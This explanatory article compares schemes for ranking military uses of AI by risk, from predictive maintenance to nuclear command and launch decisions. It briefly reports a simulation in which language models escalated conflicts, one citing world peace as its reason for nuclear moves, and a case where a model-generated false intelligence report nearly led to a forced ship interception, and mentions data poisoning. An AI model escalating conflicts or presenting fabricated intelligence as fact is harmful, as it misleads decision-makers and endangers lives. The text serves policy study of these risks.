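# Risk tiers for military AI, from logistics to nuclear launch authority

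## What is being ranked, and in what terms?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which engine parts will wear out, sort satellite images, propose targets and guide weapons. Some planners also want it to help advise a head of state during a nuclear alert. Specialists in defence and arms control try to rank these uses by danger, and several formal schemes exist. A risk tier is a class of AI uses that people judge to carry similar risk and therefore to need similar safeguards.

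The tiers rank uses of AI, not programs. The same image-recognition model can count trucks in a supply depot or search satellite photographs for missile launchers, and a mistake about the launchers could do far more harm. So it makes sense to begin with the decision type, meaning the kind of choice the AI's output informs.

### The chain of decisions

Supply and maintenance are at the low-risk end. In predictive maintenance, programs compare sensor readings with records of past breakdowns to estimate when a part will fail, so that crews can replace it first. A typical program would warn that a cooling pump will probably fail within the month. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists predictive maintenance among the uses of AI inside nuclear command systems, so being part of a nuclear system does not by itself determine how dangerous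 a use is.

Intelligence and early warning come next. This work involves detecting and assessing a possible missile attack with satellites, radars and other sources. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses a tracked object's speed, shape and altitude to label it as probably a missile or probably not. Agahi adds that a program could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a sensor whose odd readings suggest a fault.

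Planning and targeting support follows. Here AI usually takes the form of a decision support system, software that presents information, forecasts or options to a person who makes the decision. Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used several systems that propose targets and recommend munitions and strike schedules, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

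In weapon engagement, the system's output leads directly to firing. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, automatically processes radar data to identify threats for its operators. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, Patriot crews acted on incorrect signals from that automation and shot down two friendly aircraft (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

Nuclear launch is at the far end of the range. Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States only the president has it. At this level, AI might compare strike options and the casualties to expect from each. Philip Reiner, who co-wrote the 2025 primer on AI in nuclear command, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. La Nouvelle Tribune's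 *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports the remark.

In a simplified example from Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), sensors detect a launch, decision-support software combines that detection with other intelligence, and targeting software then reorders the list of targets. An error in the detection can carry through to the target list. Many of the satellites, communications links and command posts used for nuclear missions also serve conventional ones, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. A tool bought for ordinary intelligence work can therefore influence a nuclear decision.

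### How a nuclear order comes about

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn and order its nuclear forces. The American version comprises, by some estimates, more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

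Saltini and colleagues describe a simpler nuclear command system in China, with less Cold War hardware to replace, and more centralised systems in India and Pakistan, under collective oversight. Secrecy limits what outsiders know about all of these systems. The US system is the best documented publicly, and *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the country would respond to a Russian missile attack.

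| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to early-warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
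| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

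People interpret the data at every stage before the launch order. The early-warning teams weigh the satellite signal against other intelligence, and a detection during a crisis is more likely to reach the president. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, distinguishes the emergency conference, in which officials work out what is happening, from the formal decision conference, which begins once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. Advisers may not get through in time, and in Blair's account those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

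Satellites sense heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or trick that causes a false reading from one should not affect the other. American procedure requires such independent sources, a rule called dual phenomenology. In Blair's timeline, however, the radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under such pressure might order a launch before it arrives.

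Estimates of the time available differ mainly in what they include. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, starts with a missile flight time of just under thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to launch US missiles, which is two minutes for those on land and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision together. The president has only part of that time, about seven minutes according to Blair and less than ten according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

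Submarine-launched missiles can shorten all of these times because a submarine can fire from close to its target. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack but "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. A missile that arrived in less than 17 minutes would land before the president in Blair's account had given any order.

The table describes launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after a state detects an attack and before the warheads land. In the last rows, the silos empty just before the explosions begin. During the Cold War, American planners believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack only if it could retaliate even against a massive strike with little warning. A state can instead launch under attack, which in Hays's usage means waiting for the first detonations, or ride out the whole strike and retaliate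 with whatever weapons survive. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which it would choose. Waiting gives leaders more time and makes them less likely to retaliate against a false alarm, of which there have been several. It also means accepting nuclear explosions on home soil, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* calls catastrophic.

### Rules, learned patterns and language models

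"AI in nuclear systems" can refer to very different kinds of software. The oldest kind is rule-based software, which applies if-then instructions written by engineers. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) traces its use in NC3 to the Cold War, when it helped with missile guidance, targeting and the logistics of launch orders. Such a program gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can follow its steps. It fails in cases the engineers did not foresee, because it applies its rules as written even when they give the wrong answer.

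A machine learning program extracts statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people, which lets it handle images and signals too varied for if-then instructions. It can fail when a real event differs from those examples. Militaries have many records of test launches to train on but none of a large nuclear attack, the case that matters most. An adversary can also exploit the method. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs that cause a network to make a wrong identification with high confidence, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training examples.

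Large language models are a product of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many layers of artificial neurons. They produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and they can summarise, translate or draft a report on almost any subject. They also produce false statements in the same fluent style as true ones. Saltini points out that a statistical model of language can produce these "hallucinations" even when it is working normally. The models are also opaque, so an officer cannot trace the computation behind a report's conclusion.

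*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an opinionated piece for The Intercept, retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to generate an intelligence report. The generated report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but the information was false. Another sensor might contradict a false track produced by a faulty radar rule, but checking a language model's plausible account of a ship's cargo means going back to the underlying intelligence.

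It is hard to establish how far the newer kinds of AI have entered NC3. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for nuclear operations. By 2025, Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use machine learning to speed up human decisions. Mishra and Reiner still describe the tools in NC3 as narrow and task-specific, with rule-based software identifying launches. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of more advanced AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those partnerships concern research and model evaluation, not the use of AI in the warning chain.

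### Risk and strategic stability

In its simplest form, risk is likelihood (the chance that something goes wrong) multiplied by severity (the harm if it does). If a maintenance program wrongly passes a part once in a thousand inspections, and each mistake costs $200,000, the expected loss is $200 per inspection. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that a false warning leads to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year.

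The inputs to the multiplication are harder to get than the result is to calculate. A maintenance unit can count its failures, but no nuclear war has begun with a software error, so the probability of one has to be estimated without past cases. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the result is wrong by the same factor. Horowitz and colleagues observe that the possible scale of the disaster makes it hard to say how safe is safe enough. For the top of the scale, Saltini replaces the calculation with the threshold that no failure of an AI system should ever lead to catastrophe.

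Likelihood times severity, as engineers normally apply it, also covers only failures. Nuclear strategists worry about strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this stability holds only while neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation by attacking first. An AI system that accurately finds hidden missiles would threaten that stability by working as intended.

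*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of them wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads, and its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving a first strike.

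The 90-second figure is a Chinese forecast about the United States, and La Nouvelle Tribune cautions that the review does not show that AI can already locate the missiles. But the belief alone can be enough to weaken stability. The same article reports that the fear could make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state that doubts its ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation, in early warning or even in launch procedures. An analyst could in principle add such reactions to the risk formula as further outcomes, but a military cannot test a rival's fears the way it tests its own software.

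Malfunctions can do harm in the same way. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that a country attacked by a malfunctioning autonomous system might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

### The person in the loop

The likelihood term depends largely on whether somebody catches the error. Specialists describe the human role by its position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person supervising it interrupts. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running.

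In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command promised that a person will stay in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. By including "informing," the promise covers the warning data a president relies on as well as the launch order. But it leaves open which steps count as critical. A filter that removes thousands of false tracks before any operator sees them also informs the decision, and no one could approve each deletion by hand.

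Human approval can also become a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, which Horowitz and colleagues call a trust gap, leads people to ignore a machine that outperforms them. The Patriot crews of 2003 were fully in the loop, with final authority over every shot, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units and named automation bias as a factor in the loss of both aircraft.

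## How do experts rank military uses of AI by risk?

Ravi Panwar (2024), a retired Indian Army lieutenant general, proposed a scheme called the Risk Hierarchy in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. He argues that one set of safeguards for all military AI would be too lenient for the most dangerous systems and needlessly strict for the rest. Under his scheme, a Patriot battery whose crew must approve every shot would rank as a medium risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts civilian uses of AI into four levels of risk, but it does not cover military ones.

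Nuclear specialists have also proposed several schemes. Like Panwar, they rank machines that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves among the riskiest uses of AI. The main disagreement is over software that advises commanders but does not fire weapons.

### A hierarchy built around weapons

Panwar counts two kinds of harm: breaches of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, and weapons that perform unreliably in battle. He considers only armed conflict and weapons with physical effects, which leaves out cyberattacks and the "grey zone", meaning operations between peace and open war in international waters or in space. He writes that the main danger from AI in the grey zone is that a malfunction or weak human oversight could turn a confrontation into a war.

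Experts rank systems by the harm they could cause if they fail, regardless of the technology they use. An old rule-based program that could destroy a city would therefore rank above a sophisticated neural network that could only delay a delivery.

The first step is to separate weapons from decision support. Panwar then describes each weapon by five parameters.

| Parameter | Possible values | Why it affects risk |
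|---|---|---|
| Decision loop | Single platform, network or swarm | Mobile platforms are hard to control, networks are complex, and swarms can behave unpredictably |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or still learning while in use | Unintended effects become more likely as human control shrinks |
| Target | Non-lethal, lethal, or specifically seeking out people | The law exists mainly to protect people |
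| Use | Offensive or purely defensive | Defensive weapons mostly fire over a state's own territory |
| Destructive power | Nuclear or non-nuclear | Nuclear weapons, in his view, can never meet the law's requirements |

The decision loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and shooting. It all happens in one vehicle in a tank, but a networked weapon has its sensors, decision-makers and launchers in different places.

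Some of the values have unusual definitions. "Fully autonomous" includes weapons with a human on the loop, because Panwar doubts that a supervisor could control them in a fast and unpredictable battle. A person still gives these weapons a target description and limits on time and area, and the weapons then find and attack whatever matches. Weapons that seek out people include those that search for soldiers or particular terrorists, but not missiles that search for tanks, although tanks have crews. Purely defensive weapons have no offensive use, such as the American Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships.

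Three of the five parameters have three values each and the other two have two, which gives 108 combinations. Panwar reduces these to ten classes by letting some values override others. For example, a fully autonomous weapon is normally high risk, but it is unacceptable if it is nuclear, whether it works alone or in a network, and medium risk if it is purely defensive. He defines two more classes, for decision support, without using the parameters.

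| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; weapons that go on learning while in use; fully autonomous weapons that seek out people |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; armed swarms; fully autonomous weapons on a single platform; the decision-making part of fully autonomous networked weapons |
| 3. Medium | The sensors and launchers of fully autonomous networked weapons; purely defensive fully autonomous weapons; all non-nuclear semi-autonomous weapons |
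| 4. Trust requirements | Critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options to a commander in the field |
| 5. Negligible | All other decision support, including logistics and maintenance |

Panwar argues that nobody should develop the weapons at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3, he wants stricter testing and official review as the risk rises. At Level 4, his concern is that commanders may trust the software too much or too little. He would consider requiring explainable AI, which can give understandable reasons for its output, but he concedes that the techniques are immature and that commanders will need training in the meantime. He thinks Level 5 needs little more than codes of good practice because maintenance errors are usually recoverable, though developers should still check for fragile software and corrupted data.

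Panwar would ban all three classes of weapon in his top risk level, though he acknowledges objections. Some people regard a fully autonomous nuclear arsenal as the ultimate deterrent, and every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. He finds the moral case against weapons that seek out people rather weak, since armies build weapons to kill, but he would still ban them because they might breach the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

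He tested the hierarchy on more than 25 existing weapons and seven hypothetical or generic systems. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which according to a UN report hunted down fighters in Libya on its own in 2020, ranked as high risk. It would have ranked as unacceptable if it could recognise individual faces, as some reports claimed before others refuted them. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence ranked as medium risk. His rules should put a drone swarm that Israel used against Hamas at Level 2, because he records it as fully autonomous, offensive and lethal, but he lists it at Level 3.

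The exercise shows that an analyst can apply the rules to real weapons, but it does not test whether weapons at higher levels cause more harm. Some inputs were assumptions, because outsiders can rarely observe how autonomous a weapon is.

### The same five levels, revised

Jack Shanahan presents a revised version in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024). Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He and Panwar took part in the unofficial talks where experts from several countries refined the original, and presented the result in The Hague in February 2023, at the first global summit on responsible military AI.

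Shanahan keeps the five levels and the division between weapons and decision support, but he changes what belongs at each end. Level 1 now contains weapons that the great majority of states think nobody should use, permanently or for a set period, because their risks far outweigh their benefits. Membership therefore depends on what states come to agree, rather than on a list like Panwar's. His standard example is AI that replaces human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Weapons that learn while in use could also belong in Level 1. Other autonomous weapons, even lethal ones, would normally go to Level 2 or 3, so a weapon that seeks out people is no longer unacceptable by definition.

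At the other end, Shanahan limits Level 5 to software that has no part in fighting or in supporting it, such as personnel and finance systems. A program that predicts faults in combat aircraft supports fighting, so it does not fit Level 5, but it also lacks the direct connection to operations that generally defines Level 4. Two officials using his scale could therefore classify the program differently.

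He adds reversibility to the parameters, to separate temporary effects, such as jamming a radio, from lasting ones, such as bombing a bridge. He also wants assessors to consider the circumstances, including how urgent the need is, how ready the technology and its users are, and what a military would lose by not using the system. These additions bring the ranking closer to the choices commanders face, but they also make it harder to reproduce, because two assessors could judge the urgency differently and put the same weapon at different levels.

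Shanahan warns about errors that cascade from one system to another and the strategic effects of using generative AI in decision-making. But he thinks militaries may be able to tolerate more risk in critical decision support than in weapons, and he leaves decision support at Level 4.

### Schemes built around nuclear war

Nuclear analysts start from a different harm, a crisis that becomes a nuclear war. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compares five uses of AI. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The paper's chart plots the benefit of each use against its risk and colour-codes its likely effect on strategic stability.

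Hruby and Miller consider keeping communications working the safest use. AI could detect cyberattacks on the network or reroute messages around damaged links, and leaders who expect their communications to survive have less reason to escalate quickly when attacked. They rank automated retaliation as the riskiest and most destabilising use within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also see fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky and think states should consider banning them.

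They assess decision support differently in different parts of the paper. In the summary, they group it with communications as "relatively low risk" and probably stabilising. In the comparison accompanying the chart, they pair it with early warning and write that both have real benefits, but that anyone developing them for nuclear systems should consider the risks closely. Both statements can be true, because a risk that is low compared with automated retaliation may still be high by other standards. But a policymaker who read only the summary would get a more reassuring answer.

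The paper gives reasons for both views. A fuller picture of events might show a leader that no massive attack is under way, despite panic on social media, and so reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons. But a wrong analysis could pass from conventional command software into the nuclear system, or an algorithm could treat unrelated events as parts of one attack.

Early warning is hard to give a single rank because AI's effect on stability depends on the sensors, and each side can see the same capability differently. Hruby and Miller expect AI to be stabilising if it combines data from today's satellites and radars and its risks are under control. If it works with advanced sensors that can spot mobile missiles preparing to launch, it could frighten states that rely on hiding those missiles. American officials would see the tracking of hypersonic missiles, which are fast and can manoeuvre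 in flight, as a way to gain warning time, while Russian officials would probably see it as a step towards shooting the missiles down.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, sort uses by the direction of their effect. They work at CNA, an American research organisation, and wrote the report for the State Department's arms control bureau. Four areas offer ways to reduce nuclear risk:

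- keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control
- helping nuclear forces and their communications survive an attack
- giving leaders more time to decide
- helping to calm a crisis or a war

In five other areas the effect could go either way:

- operating and maintaining nuclear forces
- improving the performance of nuclear forces
- improving the performance of non-nuclear forces
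- analysis, planning and decision support
- air and missile defence

McDonnell and colleagues don't give a matching list of uses that always increase risk. They trace the added danger to three sources that can affect any use: technical failures, human problems such as misplaced trust and lost skills, and leaders' difficulty in judging how AI has changed the military balance. They drew on existing research and two one-day workshops, where specialists discussed imaginary American, Russian and Chinese forces of about 2035. The categories are therefore informed hypotheses, and nobody has measured the effects.

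Two of the uncertain areas conflict with the Risk Hierarchy. Panwar rates the risk from maintenance as negligible, but McDonnell and colleagues reason that predictive maintenance would keep more nuclear weapons ready and make them less likely to fail when a leader orders their use. They cannot say how that extra readiness would affect a leader's decision to escalate.

The other conflict is over missile defence. Panwar gives purely defensive weapons a lower risk rank because they are unlikely to endanger civilians. McDonnell and colleagues worry that leaders who trust their defences to stop retaliation could feel free to use nuclear weapons, even if the defences did not work. An interceptor could therefore pass every legal test and never harm a civilian, but still make nuclear war more likely.

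*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in October 2025, distinguishes three dimensions of risk. The first is AI inside nuclear command, control and communications systems. The second is the nuclear balance, because a state that fears falling behind might automate more of its forces or adopt launch on warning. The third is AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons that could attack an opponent's nuclear command system. Such weapons could give states without nuclear arms new ways to disrupt a nuclear power's forces.

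### What makes the same use more or less risky

Some analysts don't assign fixed risk levels. Saltini names three factors that together determine the risk: the model's characteristics, its place inside or near nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), and how much human control and redundancy surround it. Redundancy means another system can do the job if the AI fails.

The risk of using an image-recognition model depends on its flaws, its role and the safeguards around it. Suppose a model is opaque, prone to detecting objects that are not there, and vulnerable to cyberattack. Saltini considers the risk high if a military uses it for early warning without any means of verification or backup. The same kind of model could be beneficial if engineers can largely fix the false detections and security flaws, and other systems duplicate its work. Even false outputs can be useful in war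 games, where they might give officers unexpected scenarios to practise on.

Saltini would include ordinary intelligence tools in the assessment because they can also influence nuclear decisions. The three factors are a starting point for a framework that could set thresholds, but they do not yet establish how much redundancy would make up for an opaque model.

Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), weighs costs and benefits case by case. At one extreme is the decision to launch, where he calls the use of AI absurd. At the other is the auto-complete feature that helps staff write reports about nuclear weapons, which nobody disputes. Most serious proposals are in between, and he gives six conditions that make them less risky:

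- The stakes are low and mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are already pursuing something similar.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- They can compare the output with a clear ground truth, meaning a known correct answer.
- The rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails.
- Some independent mechanism can prevent the worst consequences of a failure.

Predictive maintenance meets the first condition well, unlike recommending courses of action. Choosing targets before a conflict leaves time for review, which real-time targeting does not allow. Judging an adversary's intentions is a poor task for AI because it is subjective, whereas finding the best route for a cruise missile has a measurable answer.

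Lin finds no common scale for the six conditions, so he suggests counting how many an application meets. The more it meets, the stronger the case for using AI. But the stakes are only one of the six, so an application could meet the other five and still be capable of starting a war. The conditions are therefore better for comparing two similar uses than for setting an absolute limit. Saltini's rule that no AI failure may lead to catastrophe does set such a limit, but it helps less in choosing between uses that satisfy it.

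Lin also argues that the software's risk depends on the forces it supports. A false warning is more dangerous for a state with missiles in fixed silos, because its leaders might feel they had to launch before the silos were hit. If the state scrapped those missiles, the same software would be less risky.

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, groups military uses of AI by function but does not rank them. It lists 18 "upstream" tasks, which come before a military selects and attacks a target. Eight belong to command and control, seven to information management, two to logistics and one to training. The tasks include identifying the most relevant targets, choosing weapons and estimating harm to civilians. Grand-Clément suggests that decision-makers may find AI less controversial in such tasks, partly because it is less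 visible there, and may therefore be more likely to adopt it.

### Where a tool that proposes strikes lands

Suppose a staff officer gives a program a target. The program combines intelligence about the site with data on the available weapons and returns three plans, each with estimates of damage and civilian deaths. The officer can choose one, change it or reject them all. The schemes classify this tool as follows.

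| Scheme | Where the tool lands | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Panwar | Level 4, critical decision support | If it released the weapons itself, Level 2, or Level 1 if they were nuclear |
| Shanahan | Level 4, critical decision support | If it replaced human judgement about a nuclear launch, Level 1 |
| Hruby and Miller | Decision support, which is relatively low risk in their summary and needs close scrutiny in their comparison | Validation of any data that passes from conventional to nuclear command |
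| McDonnell and colleagues | Risk-reducing under two headings, uncertain under a third | What its designers train it to favour, and how well it works |
| Saltini | No fixed place | High risk if opaque, near NC3 and without backup; possibly beneficial if narrow and independently checked |
| Lin | In the disputed middle, towards the riskier end | More time for review, or less serious consequences |
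| Grand-Clément | Command and control, mainly under mission planning | Nothing, since the tasks have no rank |
| Su and colleagues | Decision support within NC3, if the strikes are nuclear | Use with conventional weapons, which could move it to another dimension |

The two hierarchies agree, and Shanahan uses a generative model for planning attacks as his example of Level 4. But Panwar applies his test of destructive power only to weapons, so a program that proposes nuclear strikes gets the same level as one that proposes artillery fire. If the officer were removed and the programs fired by themselves, the artillery program would rise two levels and the nuclear program three, even if their analysis were as accurate as before.

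Hruby and Miller doubt that the nuclear version needs AI, because conventional software can already calculate blast, radiation and the effects of weather. AI might add a forecast of the next few moves in a conflict, if a program could learn to make one reliably by playing against itself. They also recommend that nuclear-armed states declare that such tools will always offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones.

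McDonnell and colleagues argue that designers could train an option-generating program to avoid escalation, so that a future president would hear the case for restraint even if no adviser made it. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, in their reading, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that would have led to nuclear war and only two argued against military action. Their report still places decision support in general among the uncertain uses, because it could also help leaders find new ways to threaten what an adversary values.

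Some experimental evidence counts against using language models for this work. Saltini cites a simulation published in January 2024 in which five models, used as released, tended to escalate conflicts. One model's stated reason for moving towards nuclear war was a wish for world peace. Saltini thinks that training could probably remove the tendency, but that the models' behaviour in unfamiliar situations would remain hard to predict. The result is a reason to test any such tool for escalation as well as accuracy, but it is weak evidence about a newer model that developers have trained for the task.

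Under Lin's conditions, the risk depends largely on when the officer uses the tool. The stakes are high in any case, and there is no known correct answer to compare a plan with. If the staff are preparing for a possible war, they have time to review the plans and can still write their own if the program fails. During a nuclear alert, they don't have time for that review. The last condition also becomes hard to meet, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

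### Why decision support ranks low in one scheme and high in another

Panwar starts from the premise that any weapon is riskier than any system that does not directly release one. His main reason is that decision support by definition has a human in the loop, so an error harms someone only if that person acts on it. A drone that identifies and attacks targets on its own lacks this safeguard, and he wants the strictest controls on such systems. His ranking is reasonable if harm is measured as he measures it, by civilians killed, friendly troops hit and weapons that fail.

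Nuclear analysts judge military uses of AI by whether an error could start or widen a nuclear war, which can reverse a ranking like Panwar's. Panwar treats intelligence and surveillance systems as decision support, so missile-warning software, which has no weapon attached, can rank no higher than Level 4, two levels below the Kargu-2 drone. Yet the software's errors could reach a president who has only minutes to decide. Hruby and Miller write that people might struggle to notice such an error, or to produce an independent result in time. A false warning could contribute to the deaths of millions, whereas the drone's worst likely mistake would kill people in one place.

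Severity alone does not determine the ranking, because the drone's mistakes are much more likely. The false warning in the earlier example had an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A fleet of drones that makes 10,000 attacks a year, and wrongly kills ten people in one attack out of every thousand, would have the same expected toll. The chance of nuclear war is so uncertain that the warning software could belong well above the drones or well below them. Analysts who rank the warning software first are in effect giving extra weight to a harm that can't be recovered from.

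The two sides also differ over how much protection a person provides. Panwar lists automation bias among the risks at Level 4, so he does not assume that people catch every error. His ranking depends only on some human check being better than none. That is true when comparing the same decision with and without a check, but it does not show that a poorly checked nuclear warning is safer than an unchecked drone, because their consequences are so different.

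Non-nuclear weapons still carry risk in a ranking based on escalation. McDonnell and colleagues assume that a major conventional war is the most likely path to nuclear use. Lin imagines an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help aim conventional weapons. If the same satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as a strategic threat. Panwar's parameters would account for the weapon's autonomy, but not for the target's significance to the enemy.

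Part of the dispute is about scope. Panwar says grey-zone operations need their own risk model, which someone should eventually combine with his. Until then, a Level 4 rating in his hierarchy describes legal and battlefield risk, not nuclear danger.

The difference in scope does not explain everything, because Shanahan already makes an exception for nuclear decisions. His scheme puts software that replaces human judgement about a launch at Level 1 but leaves software that informs that judgement at Level 4. Lin describes a case that blurs this distinction, in which an automated chain turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to a national leader. The chain would count as decision support because the leader still makes the decision, but the leader would have no other information with which to judge the recommendation.

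## Why do logistics and maintenance rank lowest?

A mechanic who gets a warning about a worn pump can inspect the pump, unlike a leader facing a nuclear alert. The mechanic usually has hours or days to do so, and a mistake typically means a wasted spare part or a cancelled flight. This is roughly why Panwar puts logistics and maintenance at Level 5, the bottom of his hierarchy.

### How a prediction becomes a repair

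*Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes three ways to maintain truck tyres. Crews can drive on a tyre until it bursts, which may also damage the suspension and injure someone. They can replace tyres every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever their condition, which wastes some good ones. Or they can use predictive maintenance, which does not always need AI, to replace each tyre shortly before it wears out.

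The US Air Force's main software for predictive maintenance is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). It first collects the history of component failures and readings from sensors on the aircraft, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*. Much of the history consists of notes that mechanics typed in their own words. Language-processing models extract from them what each repair involved and how long the part had lasted, as *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI* explains. That paper is by C3 AI, which developed PANDA with the Air Force.

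Next, a model turns the data into a forecast. One kind of model uses past failures to estimate how many hours a part can fly before crews should replace it. Another looks for signs of wear in the sensor data, such as a bearing that runs hotter than usual. Planners choose a threshold, and the software issues an alert when a part crosses it. A maintainer then checks the recommendation, inspects the part if possible and decides whether to replace it.

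The result goes back into the records so that developers can correct the model. But if a crew replaces a part before it breaks and nobody examines the old one, the developers cannot tell whether the alert was right. The services send many reusable parts to depots for overhaul, where technicians can see how worn they are.

### Choosing the threshold

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 identical pumps, 20 will fail in the coming month. The model estimates each pump's probability of failing, and crews replace every pump whose probability exceeds the threshold. Each needless replacement wastes $10,000, and each failure in service costs $40,000 more than a planned replacement.

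| Alert threshold | Pumps replaced | Failures prevented | Needless replacements | Failures missed | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 9 | 3 | 11 | $470,000 |
| 20% | 32 | 15 | 17 | 5 | $370,000 |
| 5% | 72 | 19 | 53 | 1 | $570,000 |

Lowering the threshold prevents more failures but also removes more good pumps. If the probabilities are accurate, crews should replace a pump when the expected cost of leaving it exceeds the expected waste of replacing it. If *p* is the pump's probability of failure, this happens when $40,000 × *p* is greater than $10,000 × (1 − *p*), so the break-even point is 20%. If a failure in flight would cost $400,000 instead, the break-even point falls to about 2.4%, and crews should accept many more false alarms.

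Suppose a $500 inspection can reliably tell a failing pump from a sound one. With the threshold at 5%, crews would inspect 72 pumps for $36,000, replace only the 19 that are failing, and miss one failure, which costs $40,000. The total is $76,000, about a fifth of the best result in the table. The unit can use a sensitive model because each false alarm costs only the price of an inspection.

### Why the Pentagon started here

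Jack Shanahan, who later revised Panwar's hierarchy, applied similar reasoning when he ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which began with predictive maintenance and humanitarian assistance. "We start with low-consequence use cases for a reason," he told an audience at the US Naval Academy, according to *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on ‘Low Consequence’ Applications*, a Defense Department article reprinted by Conservative Daily News. Part of the reason was that these uses are narrow, so their results are easier to assess.

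Shanahan said AI was not ready for nuclear command and control or missile defence, where the risk from a malfunction was much higher. He also held back on decision support, although every combatant command wanted help with it. Commanders hoped to write an operational plan in two weeks instead of two years, but in his view nobody had proved that the reward justified the risk. The policy was therefore a judgement about where to start, given the evidence at the time, and it allowed the department to move to riskier uses later.

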